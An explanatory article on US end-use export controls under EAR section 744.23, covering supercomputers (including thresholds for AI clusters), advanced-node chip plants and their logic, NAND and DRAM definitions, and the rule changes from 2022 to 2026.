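# End-use licence requirements for advanced-node chip plants, supercomputers and front-end chipmaking equipment in restricted countries

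## What an end-use licence requirement is and how these ones arose

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Under US law, whether an exporter needs one usually depends on what the item is and which country it is going to. A requirement that depends on what the recipient will do with the item is called an end-use control. Since October 2022 the United States has applied end-use controls to three activities in China: making advanced chips, building or running supercomputers, and making the machines that chip plants use. For example, an American supplier could ship an ordinary air filter to a Chinese food factory without a licence, but would need one if it knew the filter would be used to make chips at an advanced plant. If the plant is Chinese-owned, the government's default is to refuse the licence.

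The main rule is section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Section 744.23 now applies to Macau and every country under a US arms embargo (together, the restricted countries), though in practice it matters mainly for China. In November 2026 BIS added a companion rule, section 744.24, on data centres that supply computing power to companies from the restricted countries.

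### Controls on items, parties and uses

Items "subject to the EAR" include every item in the United States, every US-made item wherever it is, foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign-made goods produced using US technology, software or equipment. The EAR continue to apply when an item is sold or moved abroad. A Korean dealer who sells a used American etching machine to a plant in Wuhan is making a "reexport", and if that plant passes the machine to another plant in the city, it is making a "transfer (in-country)". Both can need a US licence, just as a shipment from California can.

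Most items subject to the EAR can go to most places without a licence. To find the exceptions, an exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B001, which covers much of the equipment for making chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production and test equipment, and the remaining digits for the entry itself. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The exporter checks these against the Commerce Country Chart, a table of destinations, to see whether the item needs a licence for a given country, as the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile explains. Most items without an entry of their own fall into a residual class, EAR99, and rarely need a licence on account of what they are.

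Unlike end-use controls, the Entity List kept by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to named parties. Exports to the foreign companies, institutes and universities on the list need a licence, often for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations. When BIS introduced the chip controls, it pointed to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Four were listed because of supercomputers that the US government believed supported nuclear explosive work, and another five because of very fast computing with military ties.

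Companies can get around a list of names by setting up new companies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a BIS rule of September 2025 that would have extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company generally stays outside the list.

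An end-use control can require a licence because of how an item will be used, even if the item is not sensitive and the customer is not listed. For example, the chips in entry 3A991 fall below the thresholds of the stricter entries. BIS controls them for anti-terrorism reasons, which require a licence for exports to Iran or North Korea but not to China. A distributor can therefore sell such a chip to a Chinese maker of lift controllers without a licence, provided nothing else about the deal requires one. If the distributor knows that the chip will go into a supercomputer in China, the sale needs a licence.

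End-use licence requirements existed long before they were applied to chip plants. The contents page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), which is part 744 of the EAR, begins with restrictions on nuclear end uses, followed by rockets and drones, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion for ships. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and to restrict exports to either. In 2022 the government extended these requirements from plainly weapons-related activities, such as making nerve agents, to the ordinary commercial activity of making processors. Most of the output of an advanced chip plant goes into things like phones and servers.

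### What counts as knowledge

A rule about future use has to specify what the exporter must know about that use. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge of a circumstance to include positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. Variants such as "know" and "reason to know" have the same meaning.

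So an exporter does not break the general prohibition in section 744.23 if a customer has thoroughly deceived it, but may well do so if it suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking. The definition puts no figure on "high probability", so companies and BIS can disagree over whether the warning signs in a given deal amounted to it. The test applies at the moment of export, reexport or transfer. What a supplier learns a year later therefore does not make the original shipment unlawful, though it is relevant to later shipments, including spare parts.

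### How a chip is made

A chip plant, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds hundreds of identical circuits on it by repeating a short cycle of steps. One machine deposits a thin film of insulator, semiconductor or metal. Another coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer and projects a pattern onto it, a step called lithography. A third etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines implant foreign atoms to change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it and measure the result. The early rounds build the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the later rounds add the metal wiring between them. An advanced chip can take a thousand or more steps and about three months to make.

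All of that is the front end. The back end begins when the finished wafer leaves for a packaging plant, which often belongs to a different company. Workers and machines there cut the wafer into separate chips, mount each on a base that connects it to the outside world, seal it and test it. (Engineers also use "back end of line" for the metal wiring, but the chip plant lays that wiring, and for the purposes of these rules it belongs to the front end.)

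The distinction between front-end and back-end steps matters legally because the EAR's general definition of "production" covers every stage of manufacture, including assembly and testing. Under that definition, a ban on supplying the production of advanced chips would also cover packaging plants. Section 744.23 therefore says that, in its paragraph on chip plants and chip design, "production" excludes back-end steps such as assembly, test or packaging that do not alter the technology level of the chip. That condition is hard to apply to some modern packaging, which stacks chips and drills connections through the silicon, using deposition and etching much as the front end does. An exporter unsure whether a step is excluded can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

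A "node" is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length such as 28 or 7 nanometres. The number once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but it has long been just a label, and no particular feature of a "5-nanometre" chip measures five nanometres. A smaller number still indicates a denser chip, and usually one that computes faster for the same power. For logic chips, which do calculations, companies' node names are a rough guide at best, and the industry measures progress in memory chips in other ways. The legal definition of an advanced-node chip therefore relies partly on physical features.

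### Which countries, and why mainly China

Group D:5 is a column in the table of countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. It marks the countries under a US arms embargo: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Macau has its own line in the table but no mark in the D:5 column, which is why the rules always name it separately. Hong Kong has no line, and US export controls treat it as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

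The State Department, rather than BIS, decides which countries belong in Country Group D:5. It does so through its list of arms embargoes, which prevails where BIS's list differs. For example, the State Department took Cambodia off the embargo list on 7 November 2025, and the D:5 restrictions lapsed even though BIS's table still showed Cambodia in the group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) corrected the table in February 2026. The decision about arms sales thus also changed the rules on chipmaking equipment, presumably unintentionally.

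It had little practical effect, because Cambodia has no advanced chip industry. China is the only member of the group that has one, with large chip plants working at or near the controlled nodes and a growing number of toolmakers. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba face much broader US restrictions that would stop most of the same goods anyway. For the remaining countries, the rule in practice prevents controlled goods from being diverted through them and blocks the occasional supercomputer project.

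### Why BIS chose to control uses

BIS justified the October 2022 rule in its preamble by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. It said smaller nodes mattered because they make chips faster and more efficient and let them store more data. Its example was the gate-all-around transistor, a newer design that it described as 50 percent faster than older types and naturally resistant to radiation, which is useful in military satellites.

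Those are reasons only for keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military hands. Two further points in the preamble partly explain why a licence should depend on what an air filter will be used for.

The first concerns what a supplier can find out. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between civilian research, commerce and the defence industry. BIS argued that this makes it harder to tell which items will be put to a forbidden use, and so weakens older controls that apply only when someone knows of a link to, say, a missile programme. BIS used this argument to justify limits on what US persons may do to support Chinese chipmaking, but the same reasoning applies to goods. A company that sells parts to a commercial plant cannot know which wafers will end up in weapons. It can often find out what kind of chip the plant makes, though, and section 744.23 bases the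 licence requirement on that.

BIS also objected to China making such chips for itself. Controls on finished chips do not address that, and controls on listed machines address it only partly, because a working plant also needs spare parts, chemicals, gases and filters, many of them too ordinary to be on the Commerce Control List. Requiring a licence for every seal or valve sent to China would be impractical, but requiring one only for those sent to advanced chip plants is at least manageable.

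The military case for so broad a rule is open to dispute. The preamble emphasises nuclear weapons and cites a US intelligence assessment that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. But the United States used computers far weaker than a modern phone to design the warheads it now deploys, so nuclear capability depends less on advanced nodes than the preamble implies. The argument from artificial intelligence and signals processing seems stronger, because more computing directly improves performance in both, and the later rules rely on it more.

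### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has amended the scheme roughly once a year, usually through interim final rules, which take effect before BIS has received all the public comments on them.

- October 2022: the rule already described created section 744.23, with China as its only target and with separate limbs for supercomputers, chip plants and chipmaking equipment.
- January 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to Macau, a special administrative region of China from which goods can easily move on to the mainland.
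- October 2023: two companion rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on chips and supercomputers, widened the end-use controls to all of Group D:5 and added a licence requirement for advanced computing chips sold to companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever those companies operate.
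- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought more foreign-made equipment under US jurisdiction and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI processors.
- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, moved the requirement for the more powerful tier of chips out of section 744.23 and into a worldwide licensing scheme, and a day later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for chip plants and packaging companies.
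- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, on conditions.
- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24, required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightened the rules for chip plants and packagers, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

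In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule. This caused confusion because the rule had also incorporated an existing licence requirement, introduced in November 2023, for companies headquartered in restricted countries. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters could not be sure whether that requirement still applied. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

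The target has shifted along the way. The 2022 controls were about places: a plant or a supercomputer in China. The headquarters test of 2023 followed Chinese companies abroad, and section 744.24 now follows the computing power that they use remotely. BIS presents this last step as closing a gap. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments through data centres in third countries. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that a recent executive order prescribes in place of "artificial intelligence", and the new rule uses it throughout.)

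### How section 744.23 works

The official consolidated text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), includes amendments only up to January 2025, so exporters have to read it together with the two rules of 2026. Its paragraph (a) contains a general prohibition on acting without a licence. An exporter can work through it as a series of questions:

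1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. Is the transaction an export, a reexport or a transfer within a country?
3. Does the exporter know, at that moment, that the item is going to a destination, use or type of user that the section describes?
4. Does the item fall within the range that the section sets for that use?
5. Does an exclusion apply, such as the one for back-end work?

The exporter needs a licence if the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. This requirement is in addition to any under the Commerce Control List, so a machine can need a licence on both grounds.

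The fourth question is where the categories differ most:

- For supercomputers, paragraph (a)(1) covers specified chips, computers and components that will help to develop, build, run or repair a supercomputer in a restricted country, or go into its parts.
- For advanced-node chip plants, paragraph (a)(2)(i) covers any item subject to the EAR, EAR99 goods included, that will serve to develop or produce chips at such a plant in a restricted country.
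- For plants whose node the exporter does not know, paragraph (a)(2)(ii) covers electronics-category equipment, materials, software and technology for developing or producing chips there.
- For chip design, paragraph (a)(2)(iii) covers computer-aided design software and technology for advanced-node chips that a plant in a restricted country will produce.
- For companies headquartered in restricted countries, paragraph (a)(3) covers certain advanced computing items sent to them elsewhere in the world, and some chip technology that they have developed.
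- For chipmaking equipment, paragraph (a)(4) covers any item on the Commerce Control List that will help to develop or produce specified tools and their parts, if that work takes place in a restricted country or if a company headquartered in one does it elsewhere.

The two paragraphs on supplying chip plants also do not apply to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, because their entries have separate licence requirements.

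The paragraph on plants of unknown node requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item will go to a chip plant in a restricted country but does not know what the plant makes. Elsewhere in the section, an exporter who honestly does not know about the forbidden use needs no licence under the general prohibition. The unknown-node rule therefore gives suppliers of chipmaking equipment a reason to find out what a plant makes.

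Under paragraph (b), BIS can notify a company that a specified shipment needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach one of the listed uses. The company then needs a licence regardless of what it knew before. A company that has received no notice must still decide for itself whether the general prohibition applies.

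## Building, running and servicing supercomputers

In August 2014, years before section 744.23 existed, BIS told the American chipmaker Intel in a letter of this kind that processors for certain Chinese supercomputer projects would need a licence. Intel applied, the government refused, and the refusal became public in April 2015. The refusal mainly affected Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, then the fastest computer in the world, whose operators had planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips.

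In February 2015 the government also put four institutions on the Entity List over suspected nuclear work: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to the October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the university had built Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine with American processors and boards. BIS listed five organisations for very fast computing in 2019, and in April 2021 it added seven more organisations to the list, including the chip designer Phytium. By October 2022 the list included seven national supercomputing centres.

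Even so, Sunway TaihuLight, a machine in Wuxi with Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in June 2016, and the university later fitted Tianhe-2 with its own accelerators. Chinese work on such processors had begun well before 2015, so the refusal probably sped up the switch to Chinese processors rather than caused it.

Listing also applies only to organisations that BIS has identified. The supercomputer paragraph of section 744.23 covers any sufficiently powerful and compact machine in a restricted country, whoever owns it, so its scope depends on how the regulations define a supercomputer.

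### The legal definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* (section 772.1 of the EAR) defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a collective maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. The text current in August 2026 has the same figures as the October 2022 original.

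A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second on numbers with a fractional part. Precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. 64 bits give about sixteen significant digits, and 32 bits give about seven. Simulations of an explosion or of air flowing over a missile repeat calculations so many times that small rounding errors can build up, so scientists often want 64 bits. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the US government also chose 64-bit arithmetic for its earlier computer controls, as the most meaningful measure of the systems that concerned it. A machine needs to reach only one of the two thresholds, so it can qualify on its 32-bit speed even if it has almost no 64-bit capacity.

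"Maximum theoretical" capacity is what the processors could do if data always reached them without delay. Real programs run slower, sometimes much slower. The Top500 ranking gives the upgraded Tianhe-2 a theoretical peak of 100.7 petaflops but only 61.4 on its standard test, so the choice of measure can determine whether a machine exceeds the threshold. The theoretical figure is more practical for exporters because they can calculate it from a data sheet without access to the machine. In 2006 the government had considered formulas that took account of memory and the links between processors, but according to the Federal Register notice, these were hard to define or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

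"Collective" means that the capacities of all the processors in the system are added together. In the same set of definitions, a "system" is any combination of equipment, parts and software that operate together to perform a function.

A note to the definition expresses the 41,600-cubic-foot volume limit in racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers. If a rack measures 4 by 4 feet and stands 6.5 feet high, the limit corresponds to 400 racks side by side, covering 6,400 square feet of floor. The space may include empty floor between racks, and adjacent storeys if a machine occupies more than one.

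The volume limit roughly tests whether processors are close enough together to work on one problem. Without a limit of this kind, all the office computers in Shanghai might count as one supercomputer, since the internet connects them. When a commenter asked what "closely coupled" meant in another note to the definition, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it meant thousands of processor cores working in parallel in the same location over a fast connection, not computers linked over long distances through the internet. Its examples of a fast connection included both InfiniBand, a specialist network for large machines, and Ethernet, the ordinary kind. It also said that this note describes a typical supercomputer and adds no requirements. An operator therefore cannot take a machine outside the definition just by choosing a plainer network.

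### Is an AI cluster a supercomputer?

Data sheets show how many chips it takes. Nvidia rates the server version of its H100, an AI chip that is also suited to scientific work, at 67 teraflops at 32-bit precision. A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops, so the calculation is 200,000 divided by 67, or about 2,985 chips. (Strictly, 2,985 fall just short, and the next one crosses the line.)

The H100 also reaches 67 teraflops at 64 bits, but only in the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once; its general-purpose circuits reach 34 teraflops. The definition uses the theoretical maximum, so the higher figure is presumably the right one, which means 1,493 chips are enough. The table uses the same method for AMD's MI250X, which the American supercomputer Frontier uses, and Nvidia's H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market with very little 64-bit capacity.

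| Chip | 64-bit teraflops | Chips for 100 petaflops | 32-bit teraflops | Chips for 200 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 95.7 | 1,045 | 95.7 | 2,090 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 1,493 | 67 | 2,986 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 100,000 | 44 | 4,546 |

A machine made of scientific chips thus reaches the 64-bit threshold first. One made of H20s would need 100,000 chips to reach that threshold, but fewer than 5,000 to reach the 32-bit one. Leading AI companies train their models on clusters many times larger than 5,000 chips, so a large AI cluster in China will usually count legally as a supercomputer, even if it runs no physics simulations.

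A cluster with the necessary capacity will usually also fit within 41,600 cubic feet. With eight H100s to a server and four servers to a rack, 2,986 chips fill 94 racks, which take up less than a quarter of that volume. A much bigger site should also qualify if some part of it that size has the necessary capacity. BIS is unlikely to accept the other possible reading, that the whole system must fit inside the space, because it would exclude the largest machines.

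A commercial data centre is harder to classify. A Chinese cloud company might have 5,000 H20s in one hall and rent them out eight at a time to hundreds of customers. The servers share a network, and the company could quickly put them all to work on one job, which is a reason to treat them as one system, especially as the test is theoretical capacity. However, servers doing unrelated jobs for unrelated customers do not obviously "operate together to perform a function". An exporter would be taking a risk if it relied on that argument.

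One commenter complained in 2023 that hitting the threshold "is not difficult", and that the rule could block even a standard laptop if it were used in a supercomputer. BIS answered that the definition had clear technical parameters, which did not really address the objection about how much those parameters cover.

### Which goods need a licence

For the most powerful AI chips the definition makes little difference, because they need a licence for China on account of what they are. (In January 2026 BIS relaxed its review of applications for some of them.) It matters more for everything else in the machine. The supercomputer paragraph, as the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes it, covers chips in six entries of the Commerce Control List, and computers, electronic assemblies and components in six partly overlapping ones:

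| Entry | Broad contents | Chips | Computers, assemblies and components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A001 | Higher-grade chips and other electronics | Yes | No |
| 3A991 | Lower-grade chips and other electronics | Yes | No |
| 4A003 | Fast digital computers | No | Yes |
| 4A004 | Specialised computers, such as optical ones | No | Yes |
| 4A994 | Lesser computers and related equipment | Yes | Yes |
| 5A002 | Equipment with strong encryption | Yes | Yes |
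| 5A004 | Equipment for defeating encryption | Yes | Yes |
| 5A992 | Mass-market and other lesser encryption products | Yes | Yes |

The encryption entries are included because much ordinary computing hardware, including many server processors and network devices, can encrypt data. Several of these entries contain goods that exporters can normally send to China without a licence.

The list is still much narrower than the one for advanced chip plants, which covers every item subject to the EAR. It excludes EAR99 goods, so an American company could supply simple cooling pipes or empty racks to a Chinese supercomputing centre that is not on the Entity List. It also covers only hardware, not the operating system or the software that shares work among the processors. Such software may need a licence for other reasons, and supplying anything subject to the EAR to a centre that is on the Entity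 List generally requires one.

The licence requirement applies no matter who designed the main processors. If a company in Shenzhen builds a cluster of Chinese AI chips that passes 200 petaflops, an American network card for that cluster needs a licence. A separate foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to many foreign-made cards and chips.

BIS expected the supercomputer provision to produce five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips and the computers containing them. The provision could have affected more than five sales a year, since few companies will apply for a licence they expect the government to refuse.

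### Which activities count

The paragraph applies when the exporter knows that a covered item is for the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of a supercomputer in, or on its way to, a restricted country. Any one of these activities is enough, so a processor that only replaces a broken one is covered. This is stricter than the EAR's general definition of "use", which joins the last six activities with "and", so that technology counts as "use" technology only if it serves all six.

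Computing centres also contain equipment that is only indirectly related to the supercomputer. A commenter asked BIS to limit the rule to direct uses, and gave the example of networking equipment for the general business network of a company that makes supercomputers. BIS agreed that an item falls outside the rule if it plays no part in any of the listed activities, but told exporters to examine first how the business network relates to those activities. A switch that connects only the accounts department is probably outside the rule, while one that also carries jobs to the supercomputer probably falls within it. Asked about items such as storage, chillers and voltage correctors, BIS replied that it takes "an expansive view" of what development and production include.

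Resellers wanted BIS to confirm that selling a supercomputer does not count as developing or operating one. BIS did so, but warned that anyone who sells a supercomputer knowing of a related violation may violate a different section of the regulations.

### Repairs and spare parts

A large supercomputer has thousands of processors and tens of thousands of memory modules, and some part fails nearly every day, so a ban on spares gradually degrades existing machines. BIS rejected a six-month delay before the 2022 rule took effect, partly because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

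Two standing permissions that cover repairs, License Exceptions RPL and TMP, are not available for supercomputers under section 744.23. RPL allows suppliers to service and replace parts of equipment that they exported lawfully, and TMP allows temporary movements for purposes that include repair. Commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to allow both for equipment that had reached China lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused, saying that parts are important to keeping such equipment running and that it no longer supported the use of these items in China. The owner of a supercomputer bought legally in 2020 can therefore keep it, but an American supplier needs a licence to send a replacement board.

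Even a repair done entirely within China can need a licence. Suppose a covered processor board fails in a supercomputer in Jinan and the operator sends it to a workshop in Beijing. BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, because somebody repairing an item is using it for a different purpose. It rejected a commenter's argument that the workshop, which only mends the board for the operator, is not an end user. Handing the board to a warehouse for storage is also a transfer. If the technician comes to Jinan instead, and the operator keeps possession and control of the board, there is no transfer, but any covered spare part the technician brings still needs a licence.

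The paragraph does not restrict the technician's labour. Section 744.6 of the EAR limits what Americans may do for Chinese makers of advanced chips, even when no American goods are transferred. In 2023 a commenter observed that supercomputing seemed to have no similar rule, but BIS replied only to the commenter's other point, about remote access to computers. An American engineer who tunes a Chinese supercomputer but supplies nothing subject to the EAR may therefore fall outside the supercomputer rules. Older restrictions would still apply if the engineer knew that the work supported nuclear weapons or missiles.

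### Parts that go into other parts

Few suppliers sell directly to a supercomputer centre. A chip usually goes to a maker of circuit boards or servers, and the server goes to whoever assembles the supercomputer. The supercomputer paragraph therefore also covers items that will be incorporated into any component or equipment for use in a supercomputer in a restricted country, and items that will be used to develop or produce such a component. BIS gives the example of a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer.

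The licence requirement here depends on where the supercomputer will be located. If an American company sells network chips to a server factory in Taiwan, knowing that the servers are for a supercomputer in Chengdu, the sale needs a licence even though the chips go to Taiwan first. The original rule covered only incorporation. BIS added development and production in October 2023, and the clause, read literally, now extends to a covered workstation on which an engineer designs a supercomputer's circuit boards.

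Server makers have many customers, so it is difficult for a chip supplier to know where its chips will end up. In the same revision, BIS added a warning sign to its guidance that applies when a customer is known to develop or produce items for companies in restricted countries that are involved with supercomputers. This does not prove where a given batch of chips will go, but the supplier has to make further inquiries before shipping it.

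BIS's guidance on storage contradicts itself. A commenter asked BIS to confirm that a free-standing storage unit, with its own case and controller, is not a "component" for this purpose. BIS first disagreed. It then explained that it does not consider such equipment controlled under the clause, because the equipment is neither a computer nor a component of one, but in the next sentence it stated that the equipment is a component. The explanation supports the commenter, and the last sentence may be missing a "not", but a supplier of storage to a Chinese computing centre would be wise to get an advisory opinion.

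### Machines at the edge of the definition

A Chinese operator with 6,000 H20s has 264 petaflops at 32 bits, well over the threshold. If it splits them evenly between two buildings a kilometre apart, no space of 41,600 cubic feet contains more than 132 petaflops, which is below the threshold. A fibre link could still let the two halves train one AI model, with some loss of efficiency. The note to the definition mentions adjacent floors but not separate buildings, so on a plain reading the two sites are not a supercomputer, either separately or together. BIS could respond with a letter requiring a licence for shipments to the operator.

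The operator might not need a second building. With two eight-chip servers to a rack, 400 racks of H20s packed side by side would have about 282 petaflops. If aisles take up half the floor, the same area holds 200 racks and 141 petaflops. Which figure applies depends on whether the volume has to include the aisles, and the note provides only that it "may". Spreading the servers out takes more floor space and cable, but both are cheap compared with the chips.

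A commenter raised a different problem in 2023, which is that a computing centre can grow into a supercomputer. A centre with 4,000 H20s has 176 petaflops and is not a supercomputer, but if it quietly buys another 600 from a third party, it reaches about 202 and becomes one. The statement of intended use that it gave its supplier, accurate when signed, is then out of date. The commenter feared having to collect new statements from every computer installation in China for every transaction, and proposed that BIS publish a list of known supercomputers instead. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputer organisations to the Entity List and that it did not expect a statement from every computer user. Exporters have to assess the information that reaches them in the normal course of business, including public sources and their knowledge of the market.

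The original supplier's knowledge is assessed at the time of shipment, so the expansion affects only what it ships after learning of it. In its guidance, BIS treats a customer's announced intention to build a supercomputer as a warning sign, even while the existing machine is below the threshold.

The most important omission is arithmetic at fewer than 32 bits. AI developers train models largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, because neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin a simulation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, some thirty times its 32-bit rate, but the extra speed does not count. (Nvidia also offers an intermediate format, TF32, that accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying. If TF32 counted as 32-bit precision, about 400 H100s would qualify as a supercomputer, but the natural reading is that it does not.) A designer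 could leave out most of a chip's 32-bit circuits with little loss of value for AI. A cluster of such chips might train models faster than many machines that legally qualify as supercomputers, without qualifying itself.

BIS controls AI chips using another measure, total processing performance, which does count low-precision work. That measure applies to the chips and the products containing them, but not to the ordinary parts around them. So the American processors, memory and network cards in a Chinese cluster of low-precision chips could remain free of this licence requirement, however powerful the cluster became.

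## Which chip plants count as advanced-node facilities

A chip plant in a restricted country counts as advanced because of the chips it makes, whatever machines it uses and whoever owns it. Once it does, a supplier needs a licence for nearly everything it sends there. BIS wrote the technical thresholds into section 744.23 itself in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) turned them into a defined term, "advanced-node integrated circuits". The definition in section 772.1 now has separate tests for three kinds of chip:

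- Logic chips qualify if their transistors are non-planar, or if their production node is 16/14 nanometres or less.
- NAND chips, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, qualify if they have 128 layers or more.
- DRAM chips, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, qualify if they have a cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

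A plant counts as an advanced-node facility if it meets any one criterion. The figures are from the text current in August 2026. The logic and NAND thresholds have not changed since 2022, but BIS has rewritten the DRAM test twice.

### Logic chips

In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and a gate on top switches it on and off. Shortening the channel weakens the gate's control, so current leaks through even when the transistor is off. To reduce this leakage, chipmakers raised the channel into a thin fin with the gate around three sides (a FinFET), and later surrounded the channel completely with the gate (gate-all-around). A separate Commerce Department rule on chip subsidies, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, gives these two designs as its examples of "post-planar" transistors.

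The other criterion relies on node names, which companies choose for themselves. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7". The old name had undersold the process, since Intel's 10-nanometre chips were about as dense as the 7-nanometre chips of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, but the change shows how easily a company can pick a new number. A Chinese plant could rename its process to avoid being classed as advanced. The definition therefore refers to a figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry document, which groups processes into ranges, though someone still has to decide which range a given process belongs in.

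The shape of a transistor is much harder to dispute than the node number, because an analyst can cut a chip open and examine it under an electron microscope. The shape criterion also covers some chips that the node number would miss. Intel's 22-nanometre processors of 2012 already had fins, so they meet the definition although 22 is well above 16. Most manufacturers adopted fins at 16 or 14 nanometres, so the two criteria cover the same chips from those manufacturers.

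The processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone clearly meets both criteria. The think tank CSIS describes it as a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and its transistors have fins. In July 2022 the Taipei Times (2022) reported that the analysis firm TechInsights had found an earlier, simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip, made for mining bitcoin. That chip was much more advanced than the 14-nanometre process for which SMIC was known. Since late 2020 the United States had restricted sales to SMIC of equipment for making chips at 10 nanometres or smaller. The 2022 threshold also covered older processes, so a plant using SMIC's established 14-nanometre process counted as advanced.

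### NAND chips

NAND makers used to fit more data on a chip by shrinking the memory cells. In the 2010s they began stacking the cells in layers instead. The number of layers therefore indicates a chip's capacity better than the width of its features does. It also indicates how difficult the chip is to make, because the plant has to etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a company in Wuhan, announced a 128-layer chip in 2020. The threshold for control is "128 layers or more", so that chip just meets it and the company's earlier 64-layer chip does not. Leading manufacturers have since passed 300 layers.

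The definition does not specify how to count NAND layers, and BIS has not made clear whether to include layers that hold no data. NAND stacks contain some of these to select or shield the other layers, so a product sold as having 120 layers might have 128 if an inspector counted them all. Putting several chips in one package should not change the count, because the note on measuring stacks applies only to DRAM, and two 64-layer NAND chips glued together are still two 64-layer chips.

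### DRAM chips

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, which stores one bit as a small electric charge. The cells sit in a regular grid. The original test covered DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line in the grid to the next) of 18 nanometres or less.

In the usual layout, a cell takes up a rectangle two half-pitches wide and three long. At a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, that is 36 by 54 nanometres, or 1,944 square nanometres (0.00194 square micrometres). Engineers have long worked on a layout that needs only two half-pitches each way, which would shrink the cell without making the lines finer. At a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, such a cell would take up 1,600 square nanometres, less than the usual 18-nanometre cell, but would still fall outside the 2022 test.

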